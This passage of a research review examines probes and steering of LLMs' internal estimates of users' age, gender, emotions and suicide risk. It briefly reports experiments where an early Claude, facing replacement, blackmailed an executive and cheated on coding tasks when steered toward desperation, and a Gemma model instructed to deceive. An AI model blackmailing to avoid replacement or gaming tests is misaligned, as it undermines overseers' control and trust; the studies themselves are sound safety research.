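A chatbot usually receives several messages from a user, so its estimate can change as evidence arrives. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* tested this with 96 artificial conversations in which a user from one age group wrote the first two messages and a user from another wrote the next three. In half the conversations, the users announced the change. After each turn, a probe at layer 20 of Llama-3.2-3B predicted the user's age group.

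When the users announced the change, the reading switched almost immediately. This is unsurprising given how informative an announcement could be. In one, a boy said he was going to bed and his mother introduced herself in the same message. Without an announcement, the switch took between zero and two turns on average, depending on the new user's age group, and was fastest for adolescents.

This could mean that the model quickly revises its view of the user, or that the probe mainly reflects the latest message. In one unannounced switch, a child's story about a pirate teddy bear was followed by a request for a memo about project deadlines. A reader who saw only the memo request would also conclude that an adult had written it.

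Researchers can test whether early evidence still affects a model's estimate of its user by keeping the later messages uninformative. *Reading Between the Prompts* did this with users who stated their group and then talked only about neutral items. After six rounds, probes on Llama 3.1 8B still identified the stated group in over 90% of conversations for age, gender, race and income, so the model's estimate doesn't depend only on the latest message.

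In OLMo 2 7B, the gender probe's accuracy fell from 100% to 44% over the six rounds. The model still seemed to have the information, since it gave a word for the stated gender a higher probability than the alternatives in 90% of conversations. The probe was trained only on introductions, so it may have stopped working as the conversation moved away from them.

Both studies used clear evidence, such as a stated age or a child's toy. Neither tested whether a few typos in a first message still lower the education estimate after several carefully written messages.

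### Cues that users do not choose

People can choose not to tell a chatbot their age or income, but it is much harder to change their usual writing style, which they mostly use without thinking. *It's How You Ask* tested whether styles associated with gender affect models' replies. The researchers had GPT-4 rewrite 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters in two styles, one with more features that are common in women's writing, such as "maybe", "isn't it?" and "we" instead of "I". Across four models, replies to this style were generally plainer. In a follow-up experiment, signalling gender deliberately, by asking for a sign-off with a typical woman's or man's name, made virtually no difference.

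For people with little schooling or money, the equivalent cues would be typos, simple grammar and talk of low prices. The minimal pairs measured how typos and grammar affect a probe. Typos lowered the probe's estimate of education in a few messages and complex grammar raised it, so a person who writes simply doesn't get that increase. But the messages didn't come from real writers whose education was known. The idea that less educated users type more errors into chatbots is an assumption, and the estimate could easily be wrong about a surgeon typing on a phone or a professor writing in a second language.

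Budget wording changed the socioeconomic reading in only one of 16 pairs, but there is better evidence that it affects replies. In their 2026 study of real conversations, Neplenbroek and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B recommended lower salaries after conversations about budget travel or job hunting and higher ones after conversations about luxury travel. They did not test whether an estimate of the user's income caused this. The model might instead have given lower figures because the conversation had been about small sums of money.

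*What gives you away* points out that privacy tools that strip names, ages and addresses from messages leave the cues in the user's style intact. Users could have another model rewrite their requests, but *It's How You Ask* notes that this uses extra tokens, so users would effectively pay for the way they write. If the people who most need to avoid the penalty have little money, they would also be the least able to afford this.

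## Do models represent a user's distress?

Unlike age or education, a user's distress can change from one message to the next. Researchers have found a good deal of information about emotion in language models' activations, both in open models with 1 billion parameters and in Anthropic's commercial model Claude Sonnet 4.5. It is harder to establish that this information describes the user, because an emotional user usually writes in emotional language and gets an emotional reply. The evidence is thinnest on the most serious question, whether models represent how much danger a suicidal user is in. The main study of replies to suicidal users did not test this.

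### Four things an emotion probe might detect

Suppose a user cheerfully writes that a huge dose of painkiller has taken all their pain away and asks for help getting more. An emotion probe could respond to at least four things in this exchange.

| What the probe may detect | In this example | A comparison that helps to isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's state | Relief | The same emotion in the user and in a friend the user describes |
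| The emotional tone of the text | Cheerful | A classifier that sees only the words |
| The emotion the reply will express | Concern | Activations in the user's message and just before the reply |
| A judgement that the user is at risk | Grave danger | The same message with a safe dose |

In most messages from distressed people, the user's emotion, the wording, the situation and the model's reply all match. For example, a frightened person uses fearful language, may be in danger and gets a concerned reply. A probe can score very well on such messages whichever of the four it detects.

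Some probes in this field clearly detect qualities of the reply rather than of the user. *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (2025), for example, describes a probe that perfectly separates empathic from unempathic text.

In *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions*, Bedoui, Greene and Cherkaoui (2026) tested seven open models with up to 9 billion parameters on 653 ambiguous requests for support, each worded in six ways, for example as a note for the record. Probes of the models' activations predicted whether a model had read more into the message than the user had written, with a balanced accuracy of 0.72 to 0.83 on types of wording absent from the probes' training (guessing would give 0.5). But the researchers recorded the activations at the last token of the reply, when the model had already finished writing.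 The probes may have recognized an over-interpreting reply, so their accuracy is not evidence of how the model had judged the user before replying.

### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied the activations of a commercial model, which they could access because they work at Anthropic, its developer. They started with 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, they had Claude write short stories in which a character felt that emotion, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics.

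The researchers averaged the residual stream over each story, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then compared the stories for one emotion with the rest:

emotion vector = mean activations for that emotion − mean activations across all emotions

They removed from each vector the main directions in which activations vary in emotionally neutral text. The reading for an emotion at a given token is how strongly the activations there point along that emotion's vector. Most of the results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

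These vectors come from stories about fictional characters, but they also responded to users. When a user described 18 months of unemployment and an eviction notice, for example, the reading for "desperate" was high, although the message did not contain the word.

That alone is weak evidence, because stories about despair share vocabulary. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) measured how well vocabulary alone identifies a story's emotion. Anthropic had not released its stories, so Barenholtz used 709 that another model had written under the same instructions, which forbade naming the emotion. Barenholtz replaced activations with static word vectors, which give a word the same numbers in every sentence, and averaged them over each story. These averages identified the right emotion out of twelve for 41% to 51% of the stories, compared with 8% for random guessing. The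 AUC for telling one emotion from the other eleven was 0.84 to 0.88. The text floor is therefore high, even though the method ignores word order.

The painkiller message is better evidence. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote two versions that differed by one digit, which changed the dose from safe to life-threatening. With the dangerous dose, the reading for "terrified" rose in the later layers while the model was still processing the user's message, and the difference was pronounced just before the reply. The user was equally cheerful in both versions and the words were almost identical, so the user's expressed state and the tone of the text can't explain the rise. The model must have combined the number with its knowledge of the drug. Barenholtz accepts that averaged word vectors cannot test scenarios like this one, and thinks such scenarios are more likely to provide evidence about the model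 itself.

The rise could still reflect either a judgement of danger or preparation for an alarmed reply. It appears early, which supports the researchers' conclusion that it reflects a judgement of danger, but a model can start preparing its reply before the user's message ends.

### The user's emotion and the assistant's

To separate the user's emotion from the assistant's, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages expressing emotions that a good reply would not share. In one, the user says that AI makes them nervous. Readings at the end of the user's message had a correlation of only 0.11 with readings at the last token before the reply. Readings over the reply itself had a correlation of 0.87 with those just before the reply and 0.59 with those at the end of the user's message.

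Where researchers read the activations therefore matters a great deal. At the last token before the reply, an emotion probe mostly reflects the upcoming reply, though this token is a natural choice because information from the whole conversation can reach it. The "loving" reading rose there in all eight conversations, whatever the user felt.

The researchers then built new vectors from dialogues in which they varied the human's and the assistant's emotions independently. They found one set of directions for the emotion of whoever is speaking and another, nearly at right angles to the first, for the emotion of the other party. So while Claude writes a reply, it represents the user's emotion separately from the emotion it expresses.

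However, neither set is specific to users. The directions hardly changed when the researchers replaced the human and the assistant with "Person 1" and "Person 2". The vectors for the other person's emotion also seem to partly encode how the current speaker might react to it. Even the best candidate for a representation of the user's emotion may therefore partly reflect how the assistant might reply.

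*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an accurate emotion probe does not guarantee that steering along its direction will change the emotion of the output. Sofroniew and colleagues tested steering with emotion vectors and found large effects. In one scenario, an early version of Claude played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and had discovered an executive's affair. It resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector, at 5% of the typical size of the activations, raised this to 72%, while adding the "calm" vector reduced it to zero.

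The researchers also gave Claude programming tasks that it could complete only by cheating. Claude cheated far more often when steered towards desperation, and in one transcript where it did so, the text showed no sign of desperation. An emotion vector can therefore change what a model does without changing its tone, and someone reading only the replies could easily miss the vector's influence.

These experiments changed the emotion behind the assistant's own behavior, so they are not evidence that Claude gives different advice when it represents the user as more distressed.

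### Do emotion vectors work on different kinds of text?

An emotion vector that captured only the style of one dataset would fail on another. Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026) tested this in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, using six emotions, including anger, fear and sadness, and versions of Llama and Gemma with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

The emotion vectors came from scenarios that a language model had written to evoke each emotion, and were then tested on pairs of other texts. Only one text in each pair expressed the emotion, and the vector had to score it higher, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. In Llama-3.1-8B, the vectors were right for 86% to 97% of pairs of crowdsourced event descriptions, depending on the emotion, compared with 77% to 96% for dialogues and 76% to 86% for tweets. These figures use the best layer for each emotion, which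 slightly inflates them, but vectors made from the test datasets themselves did no better overall.

Vectors for the same emotion derived from different datasets agree mainly in the middle and later layers. In the early layers of Gemma-2-9B, some even pointed in opposite directions.

Probe accuracy also depended heavily on the prompt. Probes at the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B identified a tweet's emotion 54% of the time when the model received the tweet with no instruction, and 79% of the time when the prompt asked it to identify the emotion. Maheswaran and Desarkar suggest that a model keeps the emotion in its later layers when it needs that information to predict the next word, and may otherwise overwrite it. Few people ask a chatbot to name their emotion, so experiments that use this prompt may overstate what a model retains in ordinary use.

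The models were also not good at working out what someone feels, even though their vectors were consistent. On a set of complicated scenarios with six possible answers, Llama-3.1-8B chose the right emotion 26.5% of the time, or 42.5% when it reasoned step by step. Gemma-2-9B was right 43.5% of the time, or 45.5% with step-by-step reasoning.

### What happens when a user mentions suicide

*Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed work on a life-threatening state in users. It examines replies to suicidal ideation, meaning thoughts of ending one's life. A person who discloses such thoughts is usually asking for support, but the message contains words that also occur in requests a model should refuse.

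The researchers gave eight models 1,504 posts from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts and about 1,700 social media posts from two other collections, SH-Detection and X-Sensitive. A ninth model classified each reply as a refusal or not. Replies counted as refusals if they refused outright, only sent the person elsewhere or offered only generic sympathy. The ninth model also checked for 29 faults, such as overlooking signs of suicide risk or giving wrong information about helplines.

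Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, refused 21% to 28% of posts, depending on the collection. Llama-3.1-8B refused 10% to 19%, GPT-4o-mini 3% to 7%, and the other five models under 3%. Faults were much more common than refusals. On the Reddit posts, 18% to 64% of replies had at least one fault, depending on the model.

To find out why the models refused, Goel and colleagues computed a refusal direction for each of the six open-weight models. They subtracted the average activations for 255 harmless instructions from the average for 255 harmful ones, after removing every harmful instruction that mentioned suicide or self-harm. If this direction predicts which suicidal users a model refuses to help, the model is probably treating their messages somewhat like harmful requests.

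For the two models that refused most, it did predict whether they would refuse outright or engage with the person, with an AUC of 0.73 to 0.90 for Phi-4-mini and 0.88 to 0.93 for Llama-3.1-8B. The other four models refused too rarely to support a firm conclusion. On one collection, the AUC was 0.94 for Gemma-3-27B, based on only 23 refusals, and 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b, no better than chance, with 20 refusals of any kind.

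The researchers then removed the refusal direction from the activations of Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B at every layer. For each model, they used all the posts it had refused and an equal number it had not. The table gives the results for the Reddit posts.

| Condition | Model | Refused | Named the suicide risk | At least one fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Phi-4-mini | 35.3% | 49.8% | 44.7% |
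| | Llama-3.1-8B | 34.0% | 73.7% | 48.2% |
| Refusal direction removed | Phi-4-mini | 18.6% | 38.4% | 71.4% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.3% | 52.6% | 71.9% |
| Random direction removed | Phi-4-mini | 31.4% | 51.9% | 47.8% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 30.9% | 74.5% | 46.4% |
| Clinicians' instructions added | Phi-4-mini | 1.7% | 100% | 2.9% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5% | 100% | 2.8% |

Removing the refusal direction almost eliminated refusals in Llama and roughly halved them in Phi. Phi's outright refusals fell from 19.7% to 0.5%, so nearly all the remaining refusals were referrals or generic sympathy. Removing a random direction had little effect, which is good evidence that the refusal direction helps cause refusals.

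However, the replies got worse. They mentioned the risk of suicide less often, and the share with at least one fault rose by more than 20 percentage points in both models. The models now answered users they would otherwise have turned away, but the answers often missed the danger.

The unchanged models refused only about a third of these posts, although half had been selected because the same model refused them the first time. Whether a suicidal user gets a refusal seems to depend partly on chance or small technical differences, as well as on what the user wrote.

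In the last condition in the table, the model received instructions, written with clinicians' help, on how to acknowledge distress, check on safety and point to help. For these Reddit posts, it also received labels describing the signs of risk in each post. The low fault rates are impressive but partly to be expected, since the instructions covered much of what the judge checked.

The instructions also moved Phi's activations away from the refusal direction. Goel and colleagues measured the average shift and applied it to Phi without the instructions, which cut refusals on the Reddit posts from 35.3% to 15.2%. Reversing the shift with the instructions in place raised refusals from 1.7% to 10.5%, but only 3.7% of replies had a fault. The instructions therefore improved the replies mostly by means other than suppressing refusal. In Llama, reversing the shift had no effect, and a random shift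 of the same size reduced outright refusals almost as much as the measured one.

### Is severity separate from the decision to refuse?

*Risk and Refusal* does not show whether models represent a user's distress. Goel and colleagues did not train a probe for the severity of a user's risk, and they say a direct test has yet to be done. It would compare posts the model refused with posts it answered at the same level of severity, then alter the relevant internal concepts and measure both the refusals and the quality of the replies.

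The refusal direction can't replace such a test. It comes from the difference between harmful and harmless requests, so it may combine a judgement that something is dangerous with the decision to refuse. The drop in replies that named the risk is consistent with this mixture, but it could also have a simpler cause. For instance, some of the lost refusals may have mentioned suicide while declining to help.

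Earlier work found evidence that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from refusal. But a user can be in danger without making a harmful request. Someone who calmly writes that they have given away their dog and paid their last bills, for example, may be in more danger than someone who asks an alarming question.

In another test, the researchers gave the models information about risk directly, by adding labels for signs such as loneliness or hopelessness to the Reddit posts. They left out the clinicians' instructions. Llama's refusals fell from 12.9% to 1.2%, but the share of its replies with a fault rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. Faults also rose significantly in three other models and fell significantly in none. This suggests that giving a model information about risk is not enough to produce a good reply. The prompt may have contributed to the faults, because it included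 an instruction not to mention the labels explicitly. A model that applied this instruction cautiously might have avoided the subject of suicide altogether.

Other researchers have read suicide risk from activations, but the results are inconclusive. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026), in *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, trained probes on four models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters to detect posts about self-harm. The best AUCs were 0.92 to 0.97 on SH-Detection but only 0.70 to 0.82 on X-Sensitive, which contains more figurative language.

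The errors on X-Sensitive suggest that the probes relied heavily on wording. The probes missed people who described self-harm in metaphors, and they flagged mental health campaigners and people writing about someone else's crisis. In those false alarms, the tone of the text differed from the writer's state. The probes also gave only a yes-or-no answer, so they could not distinguish a passing thought from a plan.

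Li, Li and Gao (2026), in *Beyond Final-Token Classification*, predicted severity by sorting 1,635 Reddit posts into four levels: signs of risk, suicidal thoughts, suicidal behaviour and a suicide attempt. A probe on one of the last layers of Qwen3.8-27B reached a macro F1 of 81.9, compared with 79.7 for the model's own answers. But they had first trained the model for this task, and they asked it about each level in turn. A model can evidently be trained to represent severity, but an ordinary chatbot may not do so when a user mentions suicide in passing. Li and colleagues claim only that the information is accessible for prediction.

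### States without a probe

There appears to be no published probe for psychosis or delusional thinking in a user. The available studies test chatbots' behaviour. *DelusionEval* (2026) uses conversations from 18 people who reported that a chatbot had drawn them into delusions, and measures whether current chatbots still behave in ways typical of such conversations. The audit by Weilnhammer and colleagues included simulated users with psychosis but did not examine activations.

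None of the probes described here targets mania, loneliness, dependence on a chatbot or distress in a child. *Risk and Refusal* includes loneliness, but only as a label that a separate classifier assigned to posts and the researchers gave to the models as text. Researchers could combine a probe for age with one for sadness to detect a child in distress, but the combination would fail whenever either probe did. If a 14-year-old writes "I'm fine, just tired", the message contains very little evidence of age or sadness.

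### Why lasting vulnerability is harder to read

A user's message usually shows their mood at the time, but it may not show a lasting vulnerability. Someone who has had depression for years may ask cheerfully for a pasta recipe, while a person in good health may send a miserable message about a cancelled flight. A probe that detected both moods perfectly would still give the wrong order if it were used to rank the two users by vulnerability.

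The emotion vectors in Claude are mostly local, meaning they follow the emotion relevant to the current words. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a more lasting representation by training a probe on dialogues in which characters' emotions were sometimes hidden or unrelated to the subject. With 15 possible emotions, chance accuracy was 6.7%. The probe was 71% accurate when the character expressed the emotion naturally, and 39% accurate when the character talked about a neutral topic.

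Even 39% is well above chance, but the probe did not work well on ordinary documents. Its readings were low throughout, and the passages with the highest readings contained little emotion. The researchers suspect that the probe had learned quirks of its training data.

Getting labels is another obstacle. Researchers can train a probe for sadness on sad stories written by a model, but training one for a history of eating disorders would require conversations from people whose history is known from another source, including conversations unrelated to food. Collections such as SH-Detection label what a post contains, so a probe trained on them can learn to recognize disclosures but not people who disclose nothing or who play down their symptoms, as some of the simulated users with psychosis did.

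*Situating Vulnerability* (2026) attributes vulnerability to the combination of a user's condition, the subject, the relationship forming with the chatbot, and technical features such as memory. On this view, the same user can be vulnerable in one conversation but not in the next. For example, a history of gambling addiction is crucial when the user asks about a loan but irrelevant when they ask about verb endings. A single fixed vulnerability score would therefore often be misleading.

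*Adaptive Capitulation* (2026) proposes that chatbots treat passing feelings such as grief differently from vulnerability tied to a person's self-worth. Its example shows that the crucial message may reveal little by itself. A user who has complained of being the only one without connections later asks which restaurants celebrities visit. The question expresses no sadness and is significant only because of the earlier remark.

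A model can use a user's earlier remark without keeping it active at every word, because its attention heads can retrieve information from earlier text. Sofroniew and colleagues found signs of this in Claude. When a text mentioned two people with different emotions and later referred to one of them again, that person's emotion reappeared in the later layers. A probe at the end of a user's latest message could therefore miss an eating disorder the user mentioned ten messages earlier, even if the model would retrieve that information as soon as it began to write a diet plan.

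## Does changing the estimate change the reply?

Researchers have changed the replies of open-weight models with 7 to 13 billion parameters by editing the models' internal estimates of their users. It is less clear how much unedited estimates affect replies in ordinary conversations. Many of the edits are large and alter more than the intended attribute. Most of the tests measure whether a reply fits a stereotype, or what the model answers when asked about the user, rather than whether the reply is worse.

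### Why a model may not use what a probe can read

A probe can pick up any pattern in the activations that accompanies an attribute, but the model's later layers respond to only some of those patterns. In the earlier three-number example, the activations were x = (2, −1, 1) and the probe for university education had the weights v = (0.6, 0, 0.8). Suppose a later layer sets how technical the reply will be, using its own weights r = (0, 1, 0), so that it responds only to the second number. Steering adds αv to the activations, which changes that layer's result by

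r · (x + αv) − r · x = α(r · v)

Here r · v = 0 × 0.6 + 1 × 0 + 0 × 0.8 = 0. The reply stays equally technical however strongly researchers steer along the probe's direction, even though the probe predicts the user's education correctly. Ablating that direction would make no difference either. The formula is only a rough guide, because real layers do more than compute weighted sums, but it shows how an accurate probe can have a direction that is useless for steering.

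Steering shows whether a state is enough to change the reply, while ablation shows whether the reply depended on it. If a model holds the same information in two places, its reply might change under steering but not under ablation.

Studies of other tasks have found information that models hold but don't use. When a model in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) chose the wrong answer from about 50 candidates, a probe on its final layer found the right one 73.9% of the time, 37 times the rate expected from guessing. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found the reverse in image models that count objects. Replacing some activations in the middle layers changed the count, although probes could read little about the count from them. A poor probe result therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks the information.

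*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) compared reading and steering in Pythia, a family of models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, using snapshots from their training. In 48 combinations of model and snapshot, probes read the target information almost perfectly. Adding the probe's direction to the activations had no detectable effect in 43 of them, made the answers worse in four and improved them in one. Xun edited only one layer at a time, so other edits might have worked better.

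A probe's direction can also mix information that the model uses with information that it doesn't use. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe for whether statements are true, in a version of Gemma-2-9B instructed to answer deceptively. They split the activations into 16,384 features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites activations as a combination of features, few of which are active at once. They then ranked the features by how closely they matched the probe's direction, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to them.

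Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. When the researchers removed features that ranked highly in both, 13% to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers flipped, depending on how many features they removed. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. Nearly all the flips went from "true" to "false" regardless of the facts, so they did not make the model more honest.

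Chen and colleagues found a similar gap for a user attribute in LLaMa2Chat-13B. When they asked the chatbot for the user's gender, it declined to guess in 88% of conversations. In one example they traced through the layers, the model predicted the right gender as its next word until the last two layers replaced it. Steering can test whether an estimate the chatbot doesn't state still affects its advice.

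### Steering a chatbot's estimate of its user

For each of four user attributes, Chen and colleagues wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on that attribute. For example, they asked the chatbot how to style hair for a formal event to test gender, and how vaccines work to test education. The chatbot answered each question twice, with the researchers steering it towards opposite estimates of the user: adolescent or older adult, male or female, some schooling or college, and low or high socioeconomic status.

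The researchers added the steering vector to ten layers at a strength of 8 for every word of the reply. GPT-4 then judged which of the two replies suited which kind of user. Steering counted as successful if GPT-4 matched them correctly, which random guessing would achieve about half the time.

| Source of the steering vector | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
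| Probes at the end of the user's message | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Probes after an added sentence about the user | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

The probes in the second row read the attributes slightly more accurately but were worse for steering. The edits made with the two sets of probes were the same size, so the difference in steering comes from their direction. Chen and colleagues suggest that the other probes steer better because they learned from activations the chatbot uses to answer all sorts of requests, rather than from activations it uses to describe the user.

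These scores show that editing the state can change the reply, but not how much the state affects replies in ordinary use, because the test compares two replies that researchers have pushed in opposite directions. Some of the questions also invite stereotypes, such as which makeup to wear to the office or how to stay independent "as I age".

Participants in the dashboard study saw some evidence of the same link without steering. The chatbot suggested dresses to one man who had not mentioned his gender, while the dashboard showed his gender as female. Chen and colleagues saw several such cases, where the dashboard's reading was wrong about the user but matched the chatbot's behaviour.

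### A stereotyped reply is not always a harmful one

GPT-4 judged which group each reply suited, not whether either reply was good. A success rate of 0.97 for socioeconomic status does not mean that the replies were harmful 97% of the time. A reply can match a stereotype and still help. Someone with little money may want to hear about cheaper cars, and the man who was offered dresses would have preferred the advice stereotypically given to men.

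Some of the steered replies were clearly worse. When a user in Los Angeles asked how to get to Hawaii, the chatbot originally suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set its estimate of the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said there were no direct flights. Recommending the cheaper flight would have been reasonable, but this claim was false and could lead someone to waste hours on a connection.

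Another question was about the central dogma of molecular biology, that genetic information passes from DNA to RNA to proteins. With the estimate set to college education, the chatbot explained this correctly. With the estimate set to some schooling, it compared the process to a game of telephone and called a protein the cell's "new copy of itself". A simple explanation can suit a beginner, but a beginner is also the least likely to notice that this one is wrong.

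The participants found more examples when they changed the chatbot's estimates themselves. One had asked for an itinerary for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, and the chatbot cut the trip to eight days after he lowered its estimate of his socioeconomic status. Another got a much shorter answer after changing the education or socioeconomic setting. Three people received more detailed answers when they set the gender to male. One woman said she was sad that the settings that gave a better answer did not match her profile.

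The participants knew which setting they had changed, and this may have influenced what they noticed. Most had a background in science or technology, and few were older than 34. Their reports identify kinds of harm to test for but don't show how common those harms are. Measuring that would require raters to score many pairs of steered replies for accuracy and completeness, without knowing which estimate produced which reply.

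### From cues to film recommendations

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, began with cues in the conversation instead of an artificial edit. They had GPT-4o write matched dialogues for 50 scenarios. In the neutral version, the user gave no cue to any particular group. The other versions each suggested one of nine groups, such as Black users, women or children. Each of the user's five messages in these versions contained a cue, such as a food, hobby or cultural reference, but no dialogue named the group. Every version ended with the same request for five films.

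The researchers measured the change in recommendations by comparing the films' plots with those from the neutral version and by counting how many more of the five films GPT-4o linked to the user's group. A human who labelled a sample of the films agreed with GPT-4o on 93% of the race labels but only 63% of the age labels.

They then compared the activations A at the end of the request, just before the reply began:

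ΔA = A(dialogue with cues) − A(neutral dialogue)

s = ‖ΔA‖ / ‖A(request alone)‖

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, so s measures how far the cues moved the activations. To choose which layers to measure, the researchers copied activations from the dialogue with cues into the neutral one, one layer at a time. They kept the ten layers where this brought the model's next-word predictions closest to those in the dialogue with cues.

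The five models were Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4. Cues that the user was Black or a child changed the film recommendations of all five, while cues that the user was White changed none. In general, the further the activations moved, the more the recommended films changed. The correlation across scenarios reached 0.87 for Asian users in Llama-3-8B and ranged from 0.49 to 0.85 for Black users, depending on the model and the measure. It was weak for adults, where the cues had little effect on most of the models.

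Some correlation is expected because a model computes its reply from its activations, so any cue that changes the films must also change the activations somewhere. The finding also shows that a single measurement, taken before the reply begins, can indicate how much the films will change. But s is only a distance, so it does not show what the model has inferred.

The researchers also combined cues to two attributes in one dialogue. The films then changed 28% to 38% less than the sum of the two separate changes, perhaps because a list of five has limited room. In Llama-3-8B, cues that the user was Black rather than White increased the share of films linked to race by 26 percentage points when the other cues suggested a woman, but by only 10 points when they suggested a man. Only 12 of the 405 such interactions that the researchers tested were statistically significant.

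### Can ablation stop the personalization?

To test whether the difference in activations caused the change in films, Yan and colleagues ablated it in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B. They averaged ΔA over scenarios to get one direction v for each attribute, scaled to a length of 1. During generation, they changed the activations h to

h′ = h − α(v · h)v

At α = 1, this removes exactly the part of h that lies along v. The researchers tried values of α up to 5 and compared the results with those from telling the model to ignore the user's demographics.

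On Qwen3-8B, ablation was up to 9.2 times as effective as the instruction at moving the films' plots away from those recommended to a user with only the targeted cue. That ratio was for age and comes from two small shifts, 0.055 for ablation and 0.006 for the instruction, on a scale where 0 means no change. The share of films linked to age did not fall significantly. The largest effect on Qwen3-8B was for race, where ablation moved the plots by 0.306 and the instruction by 0.052, a ratio of 5.9.

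A change in plots is weak evidence in any case. Yan and colleagues point out that any edit that alters the list will move it away from the comparison list, whether or not the edit removes the targeted attribute. Counting the films linked to that attribute is a better test. Their number fell significantly in only 7 of 18 settings, even though the researchers had picked the most effective edit strength for each.

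In three of those seven, ablating one attribute left the films linked to the other attribute unchanged. The clearest case was Mistral-7B, where ablating the gender direction reduced the share of films linked to gender by 16.9 percentage points, while the share linked to race rose by only 0.4. On Qwen3-8B, ablating race reduced the share of films linked to race by 13.0 points, but also reduced the share linked to age by 10.4. On Llama-3-8B, the simple instruction reduced the targeted films more than ablation did in four of six settings.

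Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate the user's identity from the topic. If a user mentions celebrating Kwanzaa, an African American holiday, and the model recommends films about Black families, it may have inferred that the user is Black, or it may have continued the subject. The ablation doesn't settle this, because v comes from the same dialogues and contains whatever the cues contributed, whether identity or topic. They claim to have traced a path from cue to activations to films, but not to have shown that the model first infers who the user is. A better test might include a user who mentions Kwanzaa only because a colleague has invited them to a celebration. The topic would be the same, but the mention would be much weaker evidence of the user's identity.

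### Training a vector to change beliefs

Vectors made from probes or averages may miss the directions to which a model responds, since nothing in their construction requires a response. Holmov and colleagues build that requirement into Belief Self-Distillation, in which matrix A compresses one copy's activations into 128 numbers and matrix B passes them to a second copy that has not seen the conversation. Written out in full, the loss that training minimizes is

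L = average over conversations and attributes of Σ b(k) log(b(k) / b̂(k))

The sum runs over the possible answers k, where b(k) is the probability the model assigns to answer k after reading the conversation and b̂(k) is the probability the second copy assigns to it. Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to a user's income being low, middle and high. If the second copy assigns one third to each answer, the loss is about 0.30. If it assigns 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.03. The loss can become small only if the added numbers bring the second copy's probabilities close to the model's.

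To change the model's estimate of a user from male to female, the researchers averaged the 128 numbers for users the model classified as female and subtracted the average for those it classified as male. They scaled the difference to a fixed length, and B added it to the activations. They tested 86 such changes on 50 conversations each. The table compares how often the model's multiple-choice answers about the user flipped with this method, with ordinary steering, which uses differences between average activations, and with random vectors.

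| Model | Belief Self-Distillation | Ordinary steering | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

Much of the advantage comes from the learned matrix B. When the researchers replaced only B with a random matrix, steering became less effective for 85 of the 86 changes in Llama-3.1-8B, 62 in Qwen3-8B and 71 in OLMo-3-7B. In terms of the earlier formula, training B amounts to searching for directions in which r · v is not zero.

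In Llama-3.1-8B, editing the model's estimate of one attribute also flipped 37% of its answers about the other 12. Some of these flips may be reasonable, since rich people, for example, are more likely to have been to university. But if the model's advice changes after an edit to income, the cause could be the estimate of education or of any other attribute.

Comparing 78% with 21% also gives the new method an advantage, because the researchers trained B to change answers to multiple-choice questions about the user and tested it on questions of the same kind, while ordinary steering had no such training. For open-ended replies they give only examples, such as a story whose main character changes gender and a different film recommendation. The flip rates therefore show that the method can control what a model answers about its user, but not how often this changes the help the user gets.

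Holmov and colleagues also found that the intentions a model attributes to its user can affect whether it refuses a request.

### Removing bias without losing recognition

Removing all information about a person's race or gender could make a model less useful. When translating, for instance, it may need to know whether a name belongs to a man or a woman. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) tested whether they could remove bias from Gemma-2-9B without impairing its ability to recognize demographics.

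The researchers gave the model lists of eight words and had it choose a label for each. Some lists contained first names, and the model chose the race or gender each name suggests. Others contained professions, such as nurse or engineer, which have no race or gender, so any consistent choice reflects a stereotype. The bias score was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's choices for each profession and an even split. In another task, the model chose the level of education for each profession, and the researchers compared its choices with American labour statistics.

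They then used sparse autoencoders to find 100 features to ablate in each layer. One method picked the features with the most influence on the model's choice, and another picked those whose activity correlated most with the labels. The results below are for the most successful edits to race and gender, and for both methods on education.

| Bias measured | How the researchers chose the features | Change in bias | Change in accuracy on names |
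|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of professions | Influence | −6.1% | +0.8% |
| Race of professions | Influence | −34.2% | −2.1% |
| Education for professions | Influence | +75.5% | not applicable |
| Education for professions | Correlation | −30.7% | not applicable |

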